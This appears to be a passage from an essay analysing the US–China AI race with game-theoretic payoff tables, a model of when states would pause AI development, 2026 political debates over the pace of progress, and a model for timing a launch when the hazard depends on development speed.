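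The evidence for the fourth assumption is mixed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that Americans and their associates have created almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. China seems more interested in applying AI to robots and industry, and its companies publish many of their models openly, which they would be unlikely to do in a secret arms race. But in 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Outsiders may find it hard to distinguish a company's plan from a government's strategy in time.

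Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute in four payoff tables for two countries. The table below combines them. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned, and only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing are right | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is much more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
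| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Countries can also cooperate | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top two rows, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A more dangerous race makes the outcome worse but gives neither country a reason to stop. In the third row, a country that expects its rival to hold back does equally well by racing or holding back. A country clearly does better by holding back only in the last row, and only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

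The case against racing therefore depends heavily on cooperation, and especially on each country being able to check on the other. Large data centres are fairly easy to find. But inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and few people have proposed penalties strong enough to deter a government that thinks it is about to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no government is certain to race and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so, so they don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

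Some cooperation requires little trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that countries could share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control. However, a frightened government might launch its AI sooner if it had a safer method, which would be an example of Binder's risk compensation effect. The method would still help if the government was going to launch anyway.

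### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to seem before a selfish state would rather pause. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. If AI escapes control, both states lose C, which can be far greater than 1.

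In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. The model also includes the gap between the states' abilities and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, the stronger state almost always wins.

Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four worlds:

- In Preemption, both race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
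- In Trust, each would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing to trust each other.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A state would pause alone if C is at least |
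|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Greater uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Values of C are hard to judge directly, but they can be expressed as gambles. At W = 1, a state with a C of 1.6 would accept up to a 39% chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory, while a state with a C of 8.9 would accept only about 10%. So a mutual pause between equals needs leaders who, without being unusually afraid of AI, would refuse a 40% chance of catastrophe even to avoid defeat and believe their rival would refuse it too.

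A clear lead makes agreement harder in one respect. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader would pause once C reached about 1.4, even if the other state did not, but the weaker state would join only once C reached about 3.6. Aschenbrenner hoped that a large lead would let the United States slow down safely. In this model, a lead makes the stronger state more willing to pause but gives the weaker state more reason to risk continuing.

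The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which the median estimate for extinction was around 5%, and 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

The meaning of "pause" is a bigger problem. In the model, a state that pauses still develops AI, only more slowly and with perfect safety. If two states are equally matched and only one pauses, it still wins about 18% of the time. If a pause meant stopping completely, a state that paused alone would face the same 15% risk from its rival's AI and have no chance of winning. With W = 1, it would then always do better to race if its rival was racing, however terrible the catastrophe. A mutual pause would still be possible, but Safe Harmony would not, because each state would again need to trust the other.

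Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders have begun to take the danger more seriously. They cite polls, warnings from researchers, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but most of it predates the American government's decision to make winning the race its official policy. Public fear of AI also doesn't guarantee that a president will have a high C.

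Leonard Dung is an author of all three papers that argue against racing, and two authors of this paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The papers are therefore not three independent judgements, though anyone can check the formulas.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

By autumn 2026 the argument had moved from essays into open politics. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rival countries. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

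Amodei and Altman had both argued earlier that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. People can want both to stay ahead and to slow down, as Aschenbrenner also assumed when he proposed using a lead to make time for safety work. But competing companies can't easily slow down alone, and they also benefit commercially if governments restrict newcomers. Their warnings deserve attention partly because the proposals would constrain their own work too.

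Trump rejected the idea within days, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States would not put on the brakes. Rendall and colleagues see this as a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan, which relied on the American government using its lead to make AI safe. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government with a lead can be more cautious, but it can also use the lead to go faster.

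Reuters reported that the two governments agreed in the same month to hold talks on AI, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Talks are far short of a treaty, and neither government promised to slow down. The channel could still make war less likely, because a government that detects an attack by a runaway AI could ask the other government whether it ordered the attack.

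### When the hazard depends on speed

The timing rule assumed that the background hazard was the same however fast people developed AI. This is true of asteroids but not of the danger from a rival that fears losing an AI race. If faster development makes an existential catastrophe more likely in each year before launch, the rule has to change.

Suppose that launching in year T requires a steady pace of development, and that the yearly hazard h(T) depends on that pace. The chance of success is

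P(T) = exp(−T × h(T)) × q(T),

and the best date is the one at which

q′(T)/q(T) = h(T) + T × h′(T).

A later launch means slower development and a lower yearly hazard, so h′(T) is negative. This makes the right-hand side smaller than h(T), so the best launch date is later than the old rule implies. Waiting another year still adds a year of exposure, but it also makes all the earlier years a little safer.

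In the earlier worked example, a hazard of 0.5% a year made year 14 the best launch date. Suppose 0.1% comes from causes unrelated to AI and 0.4% comes from the race, at the pace needed to launch in year 14. These figures are also invented, and 0.4% would be a very high yearly chance of a war from which humanity never recovered.

| How the race's yearly hazard responds to speed | Best launch date | Overall success |
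|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | year 14 | 88.6% |
| It rises with the square root of speed | year 20 | 89.2% |
| It rises in proportion to speed | year 30 | 90.8% |
| It rises with the square of speed | year 38 | 93.9% |

In the proportional case, which matches Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of transition risk at ζ = 1, the total danger from the race is the same for every launch date, so only the other 0.1% is a reason to hurry. If the hazard rises with the square of speed, slowing down lowers the total danger. In that case, a government that launched in year 14 because it assumed the 0.5% was fixed would be trying to escape a danger that its own speed had caused.

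A country acting alone controls only part of the race's hazard. If half of that hazard depends on the square of the country's own speed and the other half stays fixed because its rival keeps racing, the best date moves only to about year 22. This estimate leaves out the chance that the rival launches first. Slowing down is much more valuable if the rival slows down too, so evidence about how China responds to American restraint would be more useful than a better estimate of the present danger.

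A government that sees the world becoming more dangerous therefore needs to know where the danger comes from. Slowing AI would not make terrorists less likely to release an engineered disease, except where AI would have helped them, so the original timing rule still applies to much of that danger. But slowing AI could make a nuclear-armed rival less afraid of being disarmed, so rising tension between AI powers is, to that extent, a reason to slow down.
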